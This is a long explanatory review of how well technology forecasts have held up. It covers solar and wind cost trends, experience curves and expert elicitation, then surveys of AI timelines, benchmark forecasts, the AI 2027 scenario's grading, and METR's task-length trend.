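Even a correct forecast of module prices covers only part of the cost of solar electricity. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the rest of the system, including installation and permits, cost between $300 and $900 per kilowatt in 2023. If modules cost $260 per kilowatt and everything else costs $600, halving the price of modules makes the system only about 15% cheaper.

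Forecasters can extend a single trend for a technology's whole cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) did this for electricity from home solar systems, using data up to 2009. It forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. But a single trend can hide parts of the cost that change at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas extending its past trend would predict a continued fall.

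### Time or experience

Many engineers and economists think costs fall because manufacturers gain experience, so they extrapolate from cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, which is about 23% for solar modules.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared forecasts from experience curves with forecasts from simple trends over time for 51 technologies. The experience-curve forecasts were only slightly better, even though they used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

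This is because cumulative production usually grows at a nearly constant rate, even when annual production fluctuates, since adding up all past years smooths out the changes. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.10, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 0.02. When cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage cut in cost per doubling is equivalent to a fixed percentage cut per year. Their forecasts for solar modules by the two methods were almost identical.

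Trends over time and experience curves will give different forecasts when growth in production slows, as it must for solar and wind. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. A trend over time puts the cost of solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while the experience curve, with slower growth in production, gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

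Whether costs fall with production or with time matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. If production lowers costs, subsidies can speed up progress, but if costs fall with time anyway, the government could wait. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and falling costs is well established, but that causation is not. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same correlation.

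With a young technology, the forecaster must also decide which experience to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that this choice can change a forecast a great deal, even with the same assumed cost cut per doubling of experience. Suppose manufacturers have built one gigawatt of a new design and 14 gigawatts of older ones, and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. If only experience with the new design counts, another gigawatt of it is a full doubling and makes it 20% cheaper. If all the designs share their experience, the same gigawatt makes it about 2% cheaper.

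### Experts against trends

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts and their own with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The experts had given their forecasts as ranges in surveys. Meng, Way and colleagues made theirs from the data available at various past dates, using four statistical methods, some based on time and others on production. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell.

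The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, since their ranges were generally narrower. The statistical medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved.

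But both groups expected too little progress. Their median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as governments adopted new policies and markets grew. If so, the six results are not fully independent. The longest lead time was ten years. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias, slight over-optimism, at long lead times, so neither bias reliably predicts the error in the next forecast.

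Experts' forecasts of wind power costs changed sharply in five years. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, surveyed experts on these costs in 2015. By 2020, costs had fallen below even the levels the experts had given only a 10% chance. The laboratory estimates that each doubling of experience had cut onshore costs by two to four times the long-run rate. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the old ones.

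The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule doesn't affect a formula's forecasts, but a formula needs data, and there may be none for a technology that nobody has yet sold.

Experts may be more useful if they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is promising, although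 wide ranges could overlap with actual costs even if the method predicted poorly.

### Trends that fail

Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies in the hindcast from a set of 66, dropping 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil, sugar, maize and nuclear electricity. The choice makes sense in a study of technologies that improve, but they based it on each technology's full record. A forecaster with six years of data wouldn't have known which group a technology belonged to. One in five of the original set did not clearly improve, and the true share is probably higher. As Lafond and colleagues point out, the data come from published experience curves and not from a representative sample, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper.

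Dropping the 13 doesn't invalidate the error formula, which applies equally to rising costs, but it does mean that the hindcast can't show that technologies in general get cheaper. Nuclear power is the best-known exception. Its cost in the United States has generally risen by a factor of two or three, and Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades expert forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three.

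Trends can also change after a long and steady run. The cost of building coal power stations fell for most of the twentieth century and began to rise in about 1980. The clock speed of desktop processors rose from about 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 at the end of 2004. Extending that trend by ten years gives more than 60 gigahertz, but the fastest ordinary desktop chips of 2014 ran at between 4 and 5, because faster ones would have produced too much heat. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to add processors instead. A forecaster who had extended the trend in the number of transistors would therefore have done well.

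Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that, over longer periods, computers improved at an accelerating rate rather than a steady one. They suggest that Moore's law may hold only for periods of 50 years or less.

Their hindcast includes several breaks, so its measured errors already reflect them. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reasonable for a portfolio of technologies, but less reassuring for someone who has invested in only one.

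A growing quantity may also be approaching a ceiling. *Technological forecasting*, an article on the website LessWrong, points out that an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only a tenth lower than at the start, a difference that yearly shocks would easily hide. A quantity that at first doubled every two years would take about six years to go from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, where its growth rate would be half what it was at the start. Past data alone therefore give little warning of a ceiling, and this is also true of trend lines for AI.

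### From cheap products to their use

A cost forecast does not predict how many people will buy a product or what they will do with it. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, which had averaged 42.5% a year for three decades, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if the trend continued. They gave no error range for this projection and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. Solar still supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy, although modules became cheap slightly sooner than Farmer and Lafond's cost forecast implied. Quartz reported in 2021 that costs had fallen faster than experts expected while adoption had lagged, partly because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

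Predicting a product's uses from its cost is harder when people can use it in many ways. Someone in 1975 who extrapolated the cost of transistors to 2005 would have known that computing would be extraordinarily cheap, but she couldn't have predicted web search or online dating from that.

### Steady trends from lucky inventions

A forecaster can predict that a cost will fall without knowing which inventions will lower it, so Popper's argument doesn't rule out these results. How steadily a cost falls depends on how many separate improvements contribute to the decline.

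Suppose engineers work on 100 independent projects each year, and each has a 10% chance of cutting the cost of a technology by about 1%. Nobody can predict which projects will succeed, but on average ten do, with a standard deviation of three, so the cost falls by about 10% a year, give or take 3 percentage points. Over ten years the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 1.0, give or take 0.09, so a forecast of the cost is typically off by a factor of only 1.1.

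Now suppose that progress depends on one large project that has a 10% chance each year of cutting the cost by 63%. The logarithm of the cost still falls by an average of 0.1 a year, but the standard deviation of its fall over ten years is 0.95, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in the cost. There is a 35% chance that the cost doesn't fall at all in that time.

Solar modules, with a volatility of 0.15 a year, lie between these cases, partly because their manufacturers aren't independent. They all buy refined silicon, so a shock to its price hits them all at once and doesn't average out, however many manufacturers there are. When the price of silicon soared in early 2021, solar prices rose after years of falling.

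## Expert and crowd forecasts of AI checked against events

For decades nobody had a good measure of how close computers were to human ability, so people who forecast AI had no measured trend to extend and relied on judgment. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

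In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about AI, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to older predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI.

Other people made the opposite mistake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls saying in 2009 that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. He knew of no principle that ruled it out and no trend he could extend to a date. He still can't name a principle that would have let him foresee what happened, because the progress came from training larger neural networks and hardly anyone expected that to work so well. But he thinks he was wrong to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change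 and not from people who predicted none. "No change" is a useful baseline for scoring forecasts, but not knowing when something will happen isn't evidence that it is far away.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which the researchers' combined answer was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. The paper gives some reasons to take such answers seriously. Although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in computer hardware and in several AI tasks had been regular, and the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's.

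The median forecast was still 2060 in the mid-2022 survey, conducted just months before the release of ChatGPT, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. A year later it was 2047 among the 2,778 researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In responses from December 2024, it was 2042.

The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than any of these changes. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a median of 2116, 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. Yet high-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines could presumably do every occupation too. Researchers' answers also tend to imply later dates when they are asked how likely a milestone is by a given year than when they are asked for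 the year it reaches a given probability.

Readers can also mistake what a survey measures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In one early question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone certain of slow progress might still answer 20% for "rapid" because she expects a fifth of the panel to choose it. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first treated the answers as probabilities of the scenarios and revised its report after critics objected.

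### What a moving median means

The drop from 2060 to 2047 shows that researchers changed their minds, but it doesn't show that either date is wrong. A researcher might have given machine intelligence a 35% chance by 2047 before she saw ChatGPT and 50% afterwards, and both could have been the best estimate from what she knew. Repeated changes in one direction are more suspicious, because if she can tell that next year's news will probably make her raise her estimate, she should raise it now. But a few surveys of researchers who were all reacting to the same new chatbots are too little evidence of that mistake.

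The gap between 2047 and 2116 is different because it comes from asking researchers in the same year about two descriptions of nearly the same event. It is clear even before 2047 that at least one of those medians must be a poor summary of what researchers' knowledge supports.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. Its definition includes a robot that can assemble a model car. Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of AI forecasts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the median forecast at the end of 2024 as 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. The median had moved back by about as much time as had passed, so it was still roughly six years away. Moving the date back can be consistent, even if it looks like an excuse. Someone who sees an 11% chance of the announcement each year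 will always put the median about six years ahead until it happens. For an easier version of the question, on "weakly general" AI, the July 2026 median was August 2028.

Individual forecasters have also revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two AI forecasters, pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Their group moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

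LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than Metaculus users do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. However, the two groups use different definitions of AGI. The LEAP definition excludes physical work but requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

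The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance is closer to 2057. And if AGI arrived in 2038, that would not count heavily against a forecaster who had given it about a 20% chance by then.

### Benchmark forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and its score is usually the percentage that an AI system solves. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% in mid-2022, about a year later. It was 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025.

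The following year's forecasts were also too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and that superforecasters on the prediction site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated it more than the forecasters did. Who did worst may depend on which experts and which year are counted, but both papers report that progress was underestimated.

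The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and the questions scored so far had outcomes by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so the longest lead time was about three years. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened on four AI questions:

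| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores, and the forecasters' one large mistake about the pace of those advances affected every answer. If the outcomes had been certain to occur together or not at all, the chance of all four would be the superforecasters' lowest figure, 2.3%.

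Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

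The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Harder questions might therefore have given the forecasters more chance to show skill. On these questions, though, a typical participant didn't measurably outperform a baseline, even within three years.

LEAP's experts have also underestimated benchmark scores. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, with a median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That matched the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

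A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates the improvement. A model able to solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one model gets a lucky score is higher, because several companies test several models. The forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell how far the experts misjudged the models' ability.

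In another LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At a success rate of 80%, the longest time was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model with a time of 3.1 hours.

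The forecast is for the end of December, so it could still be right, but only if progress nearly stops. At a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates, 1.5 hours in April would become more than six by the end of the year.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. *2025 in AI predictions* grades individual forecasts for that year, including several that expected progress much too soon. Elon Musk had written that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems. Neither clearly happened, though a single miss is unsurprising for a 60% forecast.

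The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues from April 2025, in which AI systems take over coding and then surpass people at everything during 2027. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, checked its first predictions, which looked up to about eight months ahead, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that measurable quantities had progressed about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

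The writers use this figure to adjust their dates. The start of 2027 was about 21 months after they published, and at 65% speed that much scenario progress takes 32 months. The year of rapid change would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because it depends on the averaging method. It averages categories of prediction, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The writers prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider a weaker guide to how capable AI will be. They also graded their own predictions. They had always regarded the scenario as faster than their median expectation, so some shortfall was to be expected.

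Their largest benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Part of the gap may be due to faults in the benchmark rather than a wrong forecast of what AI systems would be able to do. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, enough to keep legitimate scores just below 85%.

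The accuracy of the forecast for METR's time measure depends on which version is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the writers' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

*Situational Awareness*, a longer-range essay about AGI by 2027, came out in 2024. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates the other four as open or too early to grade.

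### Adoption and economic effects

The most useful comparison between benchmarks and wider effects comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
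| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The scores that rose "soon" rose when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and some people answered before the survey showed the new scores. On the benchmarks, the median forecasts were much more accurate than those in Steinhardt's contest and the tournament. The organisers recruited participants mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, and half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their optimism about AI may have kept them from the usual error of underestimating progress. However, participants who expected such machines by 2030 were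 no more accurate over the year than those who expected them later.

Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given just $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI alone, which actually reached about $20 billion. It also forecast that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, four months before it did.

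The forecasters would have predicted public concern more accurately by assuming it would not change. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI raised it.

*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, but this is hard to interpret. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a new, lower estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, and less from slow improvement since then.

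Forecast errors on adoption and economic effects were not always in the same direction as errors on benchmarks. Both forecasts were too low on revenue and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's forecasts were too high on public concern and too low on cybersecurity. A forecaster who raised all her AI forecasts to correct for past underestimates would have made some of them worse.

The persuasion tournament shows the same thing for technology in general. Its participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

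### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Many of the people who forecast AGI also estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on these estimates. They accept that forecasting extinction is a reasonable academic activity, but think that a state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, and that these forecasts can't provide it.

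In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can use the record of similar events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can deduce the probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. Or she can offer her own judgment and point to her past accuracy.

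Narayanan and Kapoor think past accuracy can't justify trusting forecasts of extinction risk either, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and because ordinary scores barely penalize exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

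The estimates also vary widely. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed this difference, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

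Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies in defence of forecasting. She works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts when they call some risks "negligible" and say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. She argues that putting numbers on such claims would make them easier to compare and make it easier to hold people accountable for them later. She also sees value in watching estimates change. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February.

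That example supports forecasting a war ten weeks ahead, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. Hickman's argument that numbers expose disagreements is stronger, and an error in one of her examples illustrates it. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain major cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. If the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

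Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number is right, and on that point the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman suggests trusting people less if AI progress keeps surprising them. But in the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the scores so far can't be used to decide whose estimates to believe. Tetlock himself accepts part of the problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early signs are hard to find.

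Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, superforecasters' do. On the four AI questions above, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. And if nobody can estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then nobody can be confident that it is small or that restrictions would increase it.

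The two sides agree about nearer-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast benchmark scores and economic effects, and that a good record on such questions is evidence of future accuracy. But they object that easily checked milestones may mean little. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They don't think exam scores can predict whether AI will replace workers.

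### The longest lead times so far

The longest lead time at which researchers have scored probabilities across a set of AI questions is three years, in the persuasion tournament. People have checked a few forecasts over longer periods, but less rigorously.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right, apart from some errors. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come. This is impressive for a five-year forecast, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and the original scenario had no probabilities to score.

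Another forecast with a lead time of about five years did much worse on one point, the rate at which algorithms improve. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI could transform the economy, partly from how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Alexander, in a passage that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the website LessWrong, finds her close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by about 4 and multiplying it by 243.

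In the first AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2016, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do so by about 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which didn't happen. These errors suggest that researchers underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in physical work, but they are only two cases.

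The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. Nobody has yet scored a comparable set of AI probabilities made five or ten years ahead, and the survey medians of 2042, 2047 and 2050 are still 16 to 24 years away.

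## AI trends and how quickly their errors grow

In March 2025, METR reported that the software tasks AI systems can complete had been getting longer at a roughly exponential rate. This is the measure the LEAP panel tried to forecast. Forecasters can extend the trend much as Farmer and Lafond extended the cost of solar panels, but the record begins only in 2019, and growth is so fast that a modest error in the rate becomes a huge error in the forecast within a few years.

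### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes half the time. This is unrelated to a forecast horizon, so "task length" is a less confusing name.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

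ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The left side is zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% task length is 2^(a/b). If a model's 50% task length is two hours and b is 0.7, the model would complete about 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A task length of two hours means that the task would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, since the people METR timed didn't know the projects beforehand. The model is usually several times faster. Its 50% chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

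### Three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, close to the original figure, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

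A forecaster could defend any of these rates. The table applies them to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with an estimated task length of 5.3 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Task length after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | 39-fold | 5 weeks of full-time work |
| 131 days | 7-fold | 330-fold | 11 months |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 5,000-fold | 13 years |

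The ratio between the fastest and slowest forecasts doubles roughly every five months, reaching five after one year and about 130 after three. The range is still wide when a forecast uses only one period. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 110-fold and 1,200-fold over three years.

Forecasts of dates disagree less. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 31 times the task length of Claude Opus 4.5. AI systems would reach that length in February 2027 at the fastest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate, and September 2028 at the slowest. All three rates give the same answer to a company deciding whether to prepare for such systems within three years, but they differ too much to show more than a little about what AI will be able to do in late 2028.

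Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. The shorter doubling time more than triples a three-year forecast. Estimates for short periods also vary a lot. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used the older tasks and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

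Uncertainty in the task lengths matters less to the forecast than its size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times, including attempts in which the person failed. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10%. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the forecast is wrong by that factor too, however far ahead it goes. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months. METR may also have given harder tasks to more capable people, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

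The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question what the units mean. They compared how hard each task is for AI systems with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025, AI systems crossed most of the range where difficulty hardly rises, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the tasks more than the technology. This can't explain the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the trend has been exponential.

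In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the trend to forecast the task length AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best model then had a task length of about five hours, and the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, with ten months still to go, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have barely improved on the previous one, or it might already have passed what she had expected for the whole year.

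### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and does not convert it into human hours. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Nobody could have extended this line in 2023, because Epoch hadn't created the index yet. But a forecaster who knew GPT-4's March 2023 score of 125.8 and the earlier rate would have predicted about 153 for September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. That forecast would have been far better than predicting no change, but nearly a year behind actual progress.

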